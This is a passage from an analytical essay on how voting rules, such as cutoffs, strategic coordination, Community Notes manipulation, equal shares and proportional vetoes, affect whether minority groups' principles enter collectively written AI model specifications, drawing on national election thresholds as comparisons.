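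This reasoning does not help a party that stands alone, such as the FDP or the BSW. Still, the German test is more useful than the European one for designing a cutoff, because applying it means checking what the cutoff is for and whether it excludes anyone whose inclusion would do no harm. Anthropic's 2023 cutoff might not have passed, since the researchers did not know whether a longer list of principles would do harm.

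### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Vote splitting is much less of a danger when people vote on principles. A German voter has one vote for a party list, so two similar parties can split their supporters and both miss the threshold. A participant in Anthropic's experiment could agree with ten similar statements without taking support from any of them. Some splitting remains, because each person saw only a fraction of the statements and near-duplicates competed for their attention. But a result like Turkey's in 2002, when five sizeable parties divided more than a third of the vote and all missed the threshold, would be less likely.

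Losses also add up differently. If a voter's party fails, that vote elects nobody, while a participant who votes on many statements normally loses some and wins others. In the ten-principle example, everybody approves 13 statements: their own group's ten and the three shared ones. That makes 13,000 approvals in all. If all the statements that pass can go into the document, the waste at two of the cutoffs is as follows:

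| Cutoff | Wasted approvals | Lost by each member of A | Lost by each member of B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 (31%) | none | 10 of 13 |
| 85% | 10,000 (77%) | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The higher cutoff wastes more than twice as many approvals as the 50% cutoff, but it treats everyone alike, while the 50% cutoff puts the entire loss on B and C. Those two groups keep the three shared statements, but A's 600 votes were enough to pass them, so the other 400 people's votes did not change the result at 50%. A developer who tried only to minimise wasted approvals would therefore prefer the cutoff that is worse for minorities. It would be better to report how many approvals each opinion group lost.

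The case for election thresholds does not fully apply to model specifications either. A parliament can hold people who disagree about everything, because members argue and then the majority decides. A small party with seats can speak and propose amendments without getting its way. A model specification has no such process for settling conflicts between its principles, so contradictory ones can train the model towards opposite behaviours. That is a reason to be more careful about admitting contradictory principles than hostile parties.

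Fragmentation harms a parliament by making coalitions collapse, but a specification does not have to sustain a government. The nearest equivalent in a model would be inconsistent or confused behaviour. A developer can test whether more principles cause this by training models on longer and shorter lists and comparing them. Many minority principles would not contradict anything. A principle about explaining a religion's customs in believers' own terms is compatible with one about honesty, much as the CSU's members can sit with the CDU's.

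Elections also count everyone who votes, so the BSW's 4.981% was exact, apart from any counting errors. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a view held by 5% of the population would usually get between 3.6% and 6.4%.

Parties that miss a threshold can run again at the next election. The AfD and the FDP both narrowly missed the threshold in 2013, and the Federal Returning Officer's *Press release no. 34/17 of 12. Oktober 2017* (2017) shows that they won 94 and 80 seats in 2017. Supporters of a failed statement have had no comparable second vote, since neither company has published a repeat of its exercise.

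Election officials also publish the votes for excluded parties. The Federal Returning Officer's *Bundestagswahl 2025, Arbeitstabellen* reports 6,816,156 such votes and lists them by party, down to the 425 that went to a tiny socialist party. Anthropic released the votes on its statements, so outsiders can work out a similar figure for 2023. OpenAI has not published how much support its unsuccessful proposals had.

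Finally, voters know the threshold before they vote. A DEHAP supporter in Turkey in 2002 could have known that a party needed 10% and voted with that in mind. Anthropic's participants couldn't have known that a statement needed a score of 0.723, because the researchers worked out the number only after the votes were in.

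## Can small groups get past a threshold by coordinating?

Voters can change their vote if they expect a party to miss the threshold. In the 1950s the French political scientist Maurice Duverger described how people desert parties they expect to fail, which gives politicians a reason to merge small parties or not to found them. The American political scientist Gary Cox later studied when voters do this. He also described the opposite, in which supporters of a large party vote for a small ally to lift it over the threshold. All of these are forms of strategic coordination, where people with similar aims agree, openly or tacitly, to back one option so that it passes.

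A large party's supporters can change who governs by lending a few votes to a small ally. Suppose that, under a 5% threshold, the large party has 42% of the vote, its ally 4.5% and their opponents in parliament 45%, while the other 8.5% goes to parties that fail to reach the threshold. The ally fails too, so the large party has 42 of every 87 votes that count, or 48% of the seats. If one in 84 of the large party's supporters switches to the ally, moving half a percentage point of the total vote, the ally reaches 5% and the two parties together have 46.5 of every 91.5 votes that count, or 51% of the seats. But if only 0.4 points move, the ally still fails and the large party loses those votes without any benefit.

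Such coordination works best under four conditions. Voters need to know roughly how much support each party has, which they learn from polls and past results. Contests have to recur so that people can learn from failure. Somebody has to organise the deal and tell supporters about it. Those who give up their first choice need a second choice they can accept.

### Joint lists and independents

Turkish law did not let parties present joint lists, but a small party's candidates could run on a larger party's list and leave that party after the election. According to the European Court of Human Rights, a predecessor of the mainly Kurdish party DEHAP won 18 seats this way in 1991. In 2002, three left-wing parties formed DEHAP, which still fell short of the threshold, and many other attempts to form alliances that year failed.

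In 2007 DEHAP's successor, the DTP, ran its candidates as independents, who were exempt from the 10% threshold. More than 20 of them won seats with about 2.23% of the national vote, when a proportional share would have been about 12 of the 550 seats. The winners then joined the DTP, giving it the 20 members it needed to form a parliamentary group. At the same election, a small left-wing party won 13 seats by running on a rival party's list, and its members later left that party.

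Running independents takes more organisation than running a list, because supporters have to spread their votes. In Şırnak in 2002, DEHAP had 47,449 votes, while the AKP took the first of the three seats with only 14,460. DEHAP's voters would have won one seat if they had all backed a single independent, but an even split among three would have given each about 15,816 votes, enough to win all three seats.

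The method also depends on supporters living close together. A group with 2% of the vote in every province would have won nothing. Running as an independent had other disadvantages, as Gemalmaz (2018) explains in *Democracy, Free Elections and Independent Candidates*. Independents got no campaign time on state television or radio, and their names did not appear on the ballots that Turks living abroad used at the border. The European Court rejected complaints about both in 2014.

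In Poland's 1993 election, over a third of votes went to parties below the threshold. More than 30 right-wing groups later formed an alliance, Solidarity Electoral Action, which won about 34% of the vote and 201 of the 460 seats in 1997. The share of votes going to parties below the threshold fell to roughly 12%. The groups had to campaign under one name, but they never became a united party. By 2001 several had left, and the remainder won no seats.

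### Lent votes

German parties sometimes openly ask supporters of the Christian Democrats or Social Democrats to "rent out" their vote to a small coalition partner that might miss the 5% threshold (Meffert and Gschwend, 2012, *Experimental Triangulation*). Such votes helped the liberal FDP into the state parliament of Lower Saxony in January 2013, according to *Rental Votes in the German Federal Election 2013* (Stoetzer et al., 2015). But these appeals do not always work. That September the FDP won 4.8% nationally and lost all its seats. The Christian Democrats had about 41.5%, so fewer than one in a hundred of their voters could have saved the FDP, their coalition partner, by switching.

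The result surprised many experts, including Gschwend et al. (2016), who write in *What drives rental votes* that they had expected lent votes to help the FDP. Stoetzer et al. suggest that the larger party's campaign signals matter most. If so, a small party can pass the threshold this way only if a larger party wants it to. The small party also has to remain acceptable to the larger party's voters, which limits how different it can be.

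Signals from parties should matter in Sweden too, where the threshold is 4%. LSE's *Evidence from Sweden shows the importance of parties signalling potential coalition partners* (2015) explains that if parties announce a coalition in advance, supporters of the larger party have more reason to vote for the smaller one. But most people don't seem to vote this strategically. Meffert et al. (2011) ran a laboratory experiment during two real election campaigns, varying the polls and coalition signals that participants saw. The theory of strategic voting explained the choices of only a small number of participants. Most of those who voted for a party other than their favourite did so for other reasons.

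### Why participants in AI studies could not coordinate

The AI studies met hardly any of the four conditions:

| Condition | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known standings | The researchers set the cutoff after the vote | OpenAI published no level of support to aim for |
| Repeated contests | One vote | No published repeat |
| Organisers | None, and participants could not reply to one another | None, and participants never saw one another's criteria |
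| Acceptable second choice | People could approve as many statements as they liked | People ranked four answers |

Anthropic's participants met the last condition, but it gave them nothing to bargain with. In an election, a lent vote is valuable to the party that receives it because the voter gives up their first choice to cast it. When people vote on each statement separately, they can approve a second choice without giving up their favourite, so votes rarely split.

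But separate votes also prevent a group from concentrating its support. In the ten-principle example, the 100 members of C might gladly give up nine of their statements to get the tenth into the document, but withdrawing their approval from the nine would leave the tenth at 10%.

Two small groups could in principle pass a cutoff by trading approvals. B has 300 members and C has 100, so at a 40% cutoff neither group's statements pass. If each group's members also approved all of the other's statements, each of their statements would have 400 approvals and pass. The groups would have to find each other, agree on a list, trust every member to keep the bargain, and approve statements they don't support. The trade would still fail under group-aware consensus, the score Anthropic used, because nobody in A approves the statements and their score stays at zero.

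A participant acting alone can do something similar to joining a larger party's list by writing a statement that others will support. A believer who wants a chatbot to explain religious customs in believers' own terms might propose that it explain every community's customs respectfully. This would probably get far more votes, but an AI judge could apply it without ever preferring the believers' explanation to an outsider's. The statement might therefore pass the cutoff without giving the group what it wanted.

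### Fake accounts and organised voting

Real people who vote together for things they want are using an ordinary democratic freedom. Coordination becomes abuse when one person votes through many accounts, or when people give false ratings to steer the result. Anthropic's and OpenAI's studies were fairly safe from both because the organisers chose the participants. But this also stops a religious community from sending 500 genuine members, so a developer that opened its process to organised groups would need other defences against abuse.

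Catching fake accounts is harder in a one-off public vote because accounts have little chance to reappear. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) tests a method that first looks for suspicious patterns in overall results, then for accounts that repeatedly appear where those patterns occur. When simulated attackers hardly reused their accounts, the method did no better than chance at telling attacking accounts from honest ones. With heavy reuse, it ranked an attacking account as more suspicious than an honest one about 80% of the time.

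### Community Notes

The best evidence on manipulation comes from Community Notes, X's system for correcting misleading posts. Users write short notes and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta and TikTok have adopted similar systems.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the core formula:

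predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings. For a single note, this is like plotting its raters from left to right by viewpoint, with their ratings from 0 to 1 on the vertical axis, and drawing the line that best fits the points. The note's helpfulness is the height of the line in the middle of the plot, minus the average rating and the raters' leniency, and it usually has to exceed 0.40.

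Suppose the average and leniency add up to 0.3. If both camps rate a note 1, the line is flat at 1 and the note scores about 0.7, which is enough for it to be shown. If one camp rates it 1 and the other 0, the line slopes, with a midpoint of 0.5, so the note scores about 0.2 and stays hidden. A larger majority in one camp would not help much, because the slope accounts for that camp's support.

Polis, the software used for Anthropic's vote, can detect up to five groups, but X's formula places everyone on a single line, which Selvam and colleagues say typically corresponds to political orientation. If the members of a religious minority are spread across the political spectrum, they don't form a separate cluster on that line, so the formula cannot distinguish their shared objection from objections by unrelated individuals.

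By January 2025, only 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had helpful status, although about 60% of all ratings were "helpful". Another 88% of notes were still waiting for enough ratings or agreement. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share with helpful status fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, and was about 6% at Meta. These figures do not measure how much good material the rule excludes, because some notes deserve to fail. But useful corrections are clearly missing. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that the system missed 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

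A group that gets a note past the threshold may still lose it later, because X keeps updating the scores. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. Once a note became visible, people whose past ratings resembled its author's gave it more support, while people with opposing records gave it more negative ratings. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the negative ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances. The raters may have been sincere, since a visible note reaches more people who dislike it.

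Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that seem to have acted together to protect 84 posts by Rishi Sunak and other Conservatives during Britain's 2024 election. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts, and an unusually high share of the visible notes disappeared. The group did not always succeed, and Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts.

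Truong and colleagues tested the effect of such voting by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently voted down notes they thought were helpful, every helpful note stayed hidden and every published note was unhelpful. These raters did not need to coordinate. A filter is meant to remove people who repeatedly rate against the consensus, but by then the bad raters had shifted the consensus. The simulation relied on assumptions about how raters behave, so the real percentage could be quite different.

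Coordinated accounts can also fake agreement between camps. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, estimate that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold. This estimate applies to the core formula without X's other safeguards and assumes nobody else responds.

A few very active people have a lot of influence even without deception. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that 20% of raters gave about 80% of ratings, and that the most active were also the most politically polarised. When they removed the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters and reran the algorithm, 4,587 of 152,565 public notes (3%) lost their status. Both AI studies limited this problem by recruiting participants, although Anthropic's participants could still cast different numbers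 of votes.

X now compares a note's score with a second score, based only on ratings it requested from a sample of contributors. If the two differ too much, the note stays hidden. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X asked 1% of contributors, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts. Other defences have bigger drawbacks. Stricter identity checks keep out some honest people, and raising the threshold or requiring more ratings delays good notes.

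X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and may discard their ratings. This defence is riskier in a vote on values, because members of a cohesive minority vote alike by definition. A developer that copied it could discard the votes of the groups it most needed to hear from.

### Strategic ratings in preference training

Raters who compare chatbot answers can also gain by misreporting what they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this to the Borda count, which reward models can implicitly follow. In the earlier example, 60% of raters ranked three answers X, Y, Z and 40% ranked them Y, Z, X, which put the minority's favourite, Y, on top. The majority can prevent this by pretending to like Y least:

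| What raters report | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 60% | **70%** | 20% |
| The majority moves Y to last place | **60%** | 40% | 50% |
| The minority responds by putting Z first | 60% | 20% | **70%** |

In the last row, Z wins although the majority likes it least and the minority would rather have Y. A small group can sometimes gain by rating strategically, but so can everyone else, and a large group has more ratings to use.

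A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that with k raters, a fully strategyproof method may deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. The proof builds on a classic result in voting theory, under which such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. But under one existing method that isn't strategyproof, a single strategic rater could make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

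One compromise is to estimate how much weight each rater puts on each feature of an answer, then use the median weight. Raters gain little by exaggerating, because the median depends on how many people are on each side, not how far out they are. For the same reason, the median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If 60 raters give a feature a weight of +1 and 40 give it −10, the average is −3.4 but the median is +1.

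The median method is only approximately strategyproof, and its guarantees get stronger as each person provides more data. The guarantees also assume that a developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. OpenAI's participants reviewed at most 20 prompts each, which would probably be too few for a useful guarantee.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a developer can avoid rewarding exaggeration by holding a separate vote on each pair of answers and counting only which one each person prefers. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. The vote doesn't have to be winner-takes-all. In one version, the developer picks a rater at random for each question and follows that person's choice, so a group of 10% gets its preferred answer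 about 10% of the time. A single trained model can reproduce this on average.

These rules give up any measure of how strongly people care. In the worst case, a majority that hardly cares overrides a small group that cares enormously, and the random-rater version loses nearly all of the achievable benefit. The loss was limited in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, but on the chatbot answers some of the 2,387 raters ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

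Under a fixed support cutoff, a participant who values each statement separately gains nothing by lying about any of them. The proof of this covers only one person acting alone, so two participants could still both gain by trading approvals. It also doesn't rule out someone with a hundred fake accounts voting sincerely with every one.

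## Can a voting rule guarantee small groups a share of the principles?

A fixed cutoff applies to each statement separately, so no cutoff in the ten-principle example could give B or C a few places of their own without letting in at least 23 statements. Other voting rules choose the list as a whole. They take into account which statements on it each person already supports, so a group that has won several places has less influence over the next one.

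Researchers in social choice, the mathematical study of voting, developed these rules for electing committees. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) point out in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that choosing statements on a platform such as Polis is the same problem, with statements as the candidates and agreement as an approval vote.

### What a group can claim

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) defines the basic guarantee. If n people choose k statements, a group needs n/k members to claim a place, which in the example is 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100 people. A list fails justified representation if all members of a group of at least that size support the same statement, but none of them supports anything on the list.

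If we leave out the three shared statements for now, the ten most-approved statements are A's ten, with 600 approvals each. B's 300 members get none of their statements on the list. Neither do C's 100, even though they make up exactly one quota and agree completely. Aziz and colleagues prove that picking the most-approved options can fail in this way whenever there are three or more places.

A simple procedure always finds a list that passes. The developer picks the most-approved statement, sets aside everyone who supports it and repeats with the people who remain. In the example, the first three picks are one statement each from A, B and C. Everyone then supports at least one chosen statement, so the other seven places could all go to statements from C without breaking the guarantee.

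Extended justified representation rules that out. If a group has enough members to fill several quotas, and they all agree on that many statements, the group can claim that many places on the list. A can therefore claim six places, B three and C one. Formally, at least one member of the group must support that many of the statements on the list. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) defines a related version that instead counts every statement on the list that at least one member supports.

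The definition guarantees something to only one member, but Aziz and colleagues tried stronger versions and found that no list could satisfy them for some sets of votes. Some rules do better than the definition requires. Under one that Halpern and colleagues use, B's members would support at least two statements each on average.

The core is the strictest guarantee in common use. A list is in the core if no group could fill its proportional share of the places with statements so that every member supports more of them than of the statements on the original list. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2026) proved that such a list always exists, which had been a well-known open question.

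All these guarantees have a threshold. If C had 99 members, it could claim no place on a list of ten. The same would be true if it had 100 members but no statement had the support of all of them. The threshold falls as the list grows. Anthropic's 1,002 participants and 95 ideas imply a quota of about 11 people, so a cohesive group of 100 could have claimed nine ideas. But so low a quota would help fringe views as much as minority values. Eleven people who sincerely wanted AI to be an ordained minister could also claim a place, so moderation before the vote would matter even more.

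### The method of equal shares

*Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) introduced a rule, now called the method of equal shares, that meets the extended guarantee and is easy to compute. Everyone starts with one imaginary dollar, and each statement costs n/k dollars, which is 100 dollars in the example. Only a statement's supporters pay for it. They split the cost equally, except that anyone who has too little left pays whatever they have. At each step, the method buys the statement that costs its supporters least per person. It stops when none of the remaining statements has supporters who can afford it.

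Without the shared statements, the example runs as follows:

1. Each of A's statements costs its 600 supporters 16.7 cents, the lowest price available. The method buys six, which uses up all of A's money.
2. Each of B's statements costs 33.3 cents per supporter, so B's 300 dollars buy three.
3. Each of C's statements costs a full dollar per supporter, so C's 100 dollars buy one.

A, B and C get six, three and one places, the same numbers of seats they would win as parties under D'Hondt, but nobody had to declare a party and no algorithm had to sort people into opinion groups. This is a big advantage over group-aware consensus, which protects C only if the software detects it as a group.

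The survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) attributes the method's fairness to giving everyone the same amount of virtual money. Baychkov (2026), in *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*, notes that the payments voters make with this money can also help explain the outcome to them. A developer could publish how many people paid for each principle and how much money the supporters of each failed statement had left.

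The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed an older rule, proportional approval voting, in 1895. Each person adds one point to a list's total for the first statement on it that they support, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third and so on. The list with the highest total wins. When the shared statements are left out, this rule also gives six places to A, three to B and one to C.

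### How platitudes use up a group's claim

When the three shared statements are put back, the ten most-approved statements are those three and seven of A's. The list includes none of B's or C's own statements, yet it satisfies every guarantee described so far, even if the shared statements are as empty as "choose the response that has the most good qualities".

B can claim three places and C can claim one, and each member of both groups supports three statements on the list. The list is also in the core. With three places, B could not give its members more than three statements they support. B and C together could fill four places, but they agree on only three statements. So the list passes the strictest test here, even though this is the list that left B and C without any principle of their own under a simple length limit.

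Approval ballots record whether someone supports a statement, but not whether it matters to them or would change what the model does. A platitude therefore counts as much towards a group's representation as the principle the group cares about most.

The choice of rule still makes a difference:

| Rule | Shared | A's | B's | C's | Empty places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most approved | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
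| Proportional approval voting | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Baychkov's penalised version of proportional approval voting | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Under equal shares, the three shared statements cost each person 30 cents. Group A has 420 dollars left and buys four more statements, B has 210 and buys two, and C has 70, which is too little for one. The method therefore divides the remaining places roughly by group size.

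Proportional approval voting (Thiele's rule) gives B less because it counts the shared statements as representation B already has. The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén made this objection in 1899. In Peters and Skowron's version of his example, 3,000 voters back one party, 1,000 back another, and all 4,000 approve of one neutral candidate. With five seats, Thiele's rule elects the neutral candidate and four people from the larger party. Equal shares elects the neutral candidate, three people from the larger party and one from the smaller party.

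Baychkov's rule adds a statement only if it raises the total score by at least n/k, which is 100 here. B's members already support three of the chosen statements, so a fourth would add a quarter of a point for each of them, or 75 points in all. The rule therefore leaves four places empty rather than give one to B. It limits overrepresentation, and by its measure B already has exactly its share.

Equal shares also gives C a reason to hide its views. Suppose C's members pretend not to support the shared statements. The other 900 people still buy all three, each paying 11.1 cents per statement. A can still afford four statements of its own and B two, and C can buy one with the 100 dollars it has kept. C ends up with the shared principles plus one of its own. In the earlier count, C's members answered honestly and got none of their own because they had paid toward the shared statements.

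### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to put the consensus in a separate part of the document. The three shared statements go in first, without using up any group's share, and equal shares then fills ten further places with six of A's statements, three of B's and one of C's. The drawback is that the list grows to 13 principles. If the total has to stay at ten, only seven places remain, the quota rises to 143 people and C falls short again.

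The developer also has to decide what counts as consensus. When Halpern and colleagues tested their methods on real Polis conversations, several comments had almost universal approval, which made the guarantees trivial to meet. They therefore removed every comment that more than 60% of participants approved of, and they suggest that this may also make sense in practice. But 60% would have been a bad cutoff for Anthropic's vote, because the larger opinion group made up about 65% of the people Polis had grouped. A statement that this group supported unanimously and the other group rejected would have counted as consensus. A developer could use a high score for group-aware consensus instead, but the result would then depend on clustering again.

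Another option is to change only how the developer fills the place that equal shares leaves empty. Developers commonly choose the most-approved remaining statement, which gives A a fifth statement. The developer could instead pick the statement whose supporters have the most money left. C has 70 dollars, A 20 and B 10, so C would get the place. Some electoral systems similarly award their last seats to the parties with the largest remainders.

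Limiting the list's total length would help too. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) sets a word limit for the whole list and lets each group control its share of the words. Suppose the example's list can have 200 words and each shared platitude takes eight. After everyone has contributed words to those platitudes, equal shares would leave C with more than 17 words, enough for a short principle about explaining a religion's customs in believers' own terms. The drawback is that a word limit favours slogans, which are short but often vague.

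A more radical repair changes what counts as being represented. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) ask people how well a statement captures their view, and match each of n people to one of k statements, so that every statement represents an equal number of people. Their guarantee, balanced justified representation, is that if at least n/k people would all give some statement a certain rating or higher, at least one of them is matched to a statement they rate at least that highly.

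They chose this definition because spreading representation over several statements would produce "slates of vague, inoffensive statements". In one of their examples, two people choose two statements. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and both rate two compromise statements 2. Extended justified representation adds up the ratings, so it requires the two compromises because 2 + 2 is more than 3, while the balanced version requires the two specific statements.

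In the example of 1,000 people, suppose everyone rates their own group's statements 6 and the shared ones 4. Balanced justified representation then requires six of A's statements, three of B's and one of C's, so all the shared ones are left out. That works better for a summary of public opinion, where readers want to know what people disagree about, than for a model specification. A member of C is affected by all ten principles in a specification, including the nine that represent other groups. Leaving out the shared principles could easily make the specification worse for everyone.

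### When each person votes on only a few statements

These rules assume that everyone has voted on every statement. In Taiwan's Polis conversation about Uber, participants voted on about 5% of the comments on average. In Anthropic's experiment, each participant would have voted on at most about 14% of the surviving statements. In a typical group of 11, only one or two people would have seen any particular statement, too few to tell whether all 11 supported it.

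Halpern and colleagues proved that choosing in advance which statements to show people requires impractically many participants in the worst case. For some list lengths, the number needed grows at least with the eleventh power of the number of statements, so doubling the statements multiplies the participants by at least about 2,000. Their alternative starts with any list and shows new participants the whole list plus some other statements. It uses their answers to estimate whether swapping a listed statement for an unlisted one would raise the list's score under proportional approval voting. It makes the best swap and repeats the process until no unlisted statement would add much to the score.

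In theory, this needs far fewer people, but still an impractical number. For ten places, 275 statements and 20 votes per person, the proof shows that about 900 billion participants are enough for it to succeed 95% of the time. A weaker guarantee, which protects only groups of twice the usual size, needs about 500 million. These are upper limits for the worst possible set of votes, so the experiments are a better guide.

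The researchers used 13 Polis conversations with between 87 and 1,000 participants, and filled in the missing votes with software predictions so that they could check the results. They gave their methods only 20 votes per person and asked for lists of five, seven or ten comments. The better method met a test that ensures extended justified representation in 83% of cases. In the rest it came close enough to protect any group a third larger than the normal size. Choosing the most-approved comments failed the same test in 38% of cases, even with every vote available. (Failing it does not prove that a group lost out, because a list can satisfy the guarantee without passing the test.)

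A more polarised dataset combined votes from two Reddit forums, one for general politics and one for conservatives. When the ten most-approved comments were selected, about a quarter of the 608 voters supported at most one of them. A proportional list based on all the votes cut that share to under a tenth. The method with 20 votes per person did about as well, although there were 2,135 comments.

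Anthropic could not have used this method without changes. It requires each person to vote on more statements than the list has places, so that the software can calculate how much of the current list they support. Anthropic's list had room for 95 ideas, and its participants cast about 38 votes each. A developer that wants proportional results must choose a shorter list, ask more of each person or predict the missing votes. Prediction is least reliable for people with unusual views, whom the guarantee is meant to protect.

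### Statements drafted by a language model

A group can also go unrepresented because nobody wrote a statement that all its members would support. In generative social choice, a language model drafts the statements. The model must predict how a given person would rate any statement and write a statement that a group of a given size would rate highly. To fill five places for 100 people, the procedure looks for the statement that would best satisfy a group of 20, adds it, sets those 20 people aside and repeats with the rest. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model did both tasks perfectly, the result would satisfy balanced justified representation against every statement anyone could write.

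The researchers tried the procedure on abortion policy in August 2024. A hundred US residents described their views, and GPT-4o drafted five statements. Three were clearly for abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one to make the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well".

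Most of this success may not be due to the voting theory. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write five statements from the same responses, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings and three gave a rating below "well".

The pilot also shows how a view can be left out when its supporters fall short of the quota. One of the simpler method's statements called for criminalising abortion in all cases. Five people in the second sample rated it "exceptionally" and gave a lower rating to the statement the proportional method matched them with. A group needed 20 people to claim one of the five places, so leaving this group out did not break the guarantee. A list of 20 statements would have lowered the quota to five people.

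Boehmer and colleagues worked out what happens when the language model makes mistakes. If the model can find only statements with 80% of the support of the best possible one, a group has to be 25% larger to be sure of its claim. If the model's predicted ratings can be wrong by one point, a group may end up with a statement two points worse than one it could have claimed. They also mention an earlier pilot of the procedure, with hundreds of participants, on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users.

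The researchers tested their version on three sets of drug reviews and a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Each drug reviewer controlled two words of a 160-word list, and each of the 41 people from Bowling Green controlled four words of a 164-word list. The researchers then checked sample statements to see whether a large enough group would have preferred them to what its members got. This failure occurred for between 5% and 19% of the sample statements, compared with 13% to 68% for four simpler methods.

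However, GPT-4o supplied the ratings in this test, and none of the people whose opinions it used saw the lists. If the model is wrong about a small religion, it could write a poor statement for the believers and then wrongly predict that they would like it. Newer models may write and predict better, but the members should still make the final decision. Fish and colleagues suggest a final vote in which participants compare the drafted list with statements that other participants wrote. The developer would adopt the list only if no participant's statement showed that the list broke a guarantee.

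### When the chosen principles contradict one another

A proportional list can easily contain both A's principle about liberty and B's principle about welfare, even if they conflict. This is an advantage in a summary of opinions, and Boehmer and colleagues deliberately allow conflicting statements, but a model has to give one answer at a time. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues observe in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that a proportional set can protect minorities even if no single statement in it represents common ground.

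A fair share of the list also does not guarantee a fair share of influence. Suppose the list has six of A's principles, three of B's and one of C's, and an AI judge draws one at random for each comparison, as in the original form of Constitutional AI. If only the liberty and welfare principles are relevant to a question, the judge draws them equally often and their effects cancel out. A then has no more influence than B, despite having twice as many members, and the model answers as it did before this training. If all six of A's principles favour one answer and all three of B's favour another, the judge picks A's answer about two-thirds of the time. With the weak penalty from the earlier example, training can make the model give A's answer more than 99% of the time.

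A developer could bar any statement that contradicts one already on the list. Equal shares adds the larger group's statements first because each supporter uses less of their share, so A's liberty principle would go in and keep out B's welfare principle. B has nine other statements and could still fill its three places. But if its members cared most about welfare, they would suffer a serious loss that you couldn't see by counting places. A group with only one statement would have no substitute if it were barred, so a ban on contradictions removes the guarantee for the groups with the fewest alternatives.

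Narrower wording would often avoid the problem. A principle about explaining a religion's customs in believers' own terms applies to few questions and contradicts very little. A language model that drafts statements for each group could also word them to fit the principles already chosen, although neither of the two drafting studies tested this.

Even without contradictions, a principle chosen by a proportional rule may have little support outside one group. Dong and colleagues distinguish choosing a list that is fair as a whole from deciding which options society can accept, where each option has to be defensible by itself. A model specification arguably needs both, since every user is subject to every principle. Equal shares addresses only the fairness of the list. It counts only approvals, so it treats C's principle the same whether the other 900 people strongly object to it or have no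 view on it.

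## Can a voting rule let small groups block what they most object to?

Equal shares can give a small group a principle of its own, but it doesn't let the group keep out a principle it finds intolerable. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) explains that this matters more when people can't ignore the items they dislike. Guests at a buffet can skip dishes, but if a university department adopts ten binding guidelines for supervising PhD students, everybody has to follow all ten. A group may then care more about keeping out what it objects to than about getting something it likes. A model specification is more like the guidelines than the buffet.

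In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 10% of the voters, for example, can block roughly the 10% of options it likes least. The options that no group can block make up the proportional veto core.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

Moulin's rule needs rankings, not just approvals. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) states his condition exactly. With n voters and m options, a group T blocks an option if all its members prefer every option in some set S to it, and

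|T| ÷ n > 1 − |S| ÷ m

A group with 30% of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains more than 70% of all the options.

The ten-principle example has 33 statements. C has a tenth of the people, so to block a statement, its members must all prefer more than 29.7 others to it, which means at least 30. C can therefore block the three statements at the bottom of its ranking. By the same calculation, B can block nine and A can block 19. That makes 31 vetoes for 33 statements, so the three groups together can't block every statement. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) confirms that at least one option always remains, and gives an efficient way to find all the options that do. Moulin showed that larger vetoes would sometimes leave no options.

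Unlike group-aware consensus, Moulin's rule gives C the same three vetoes whether or not an algorithm detects it as an opinion group.

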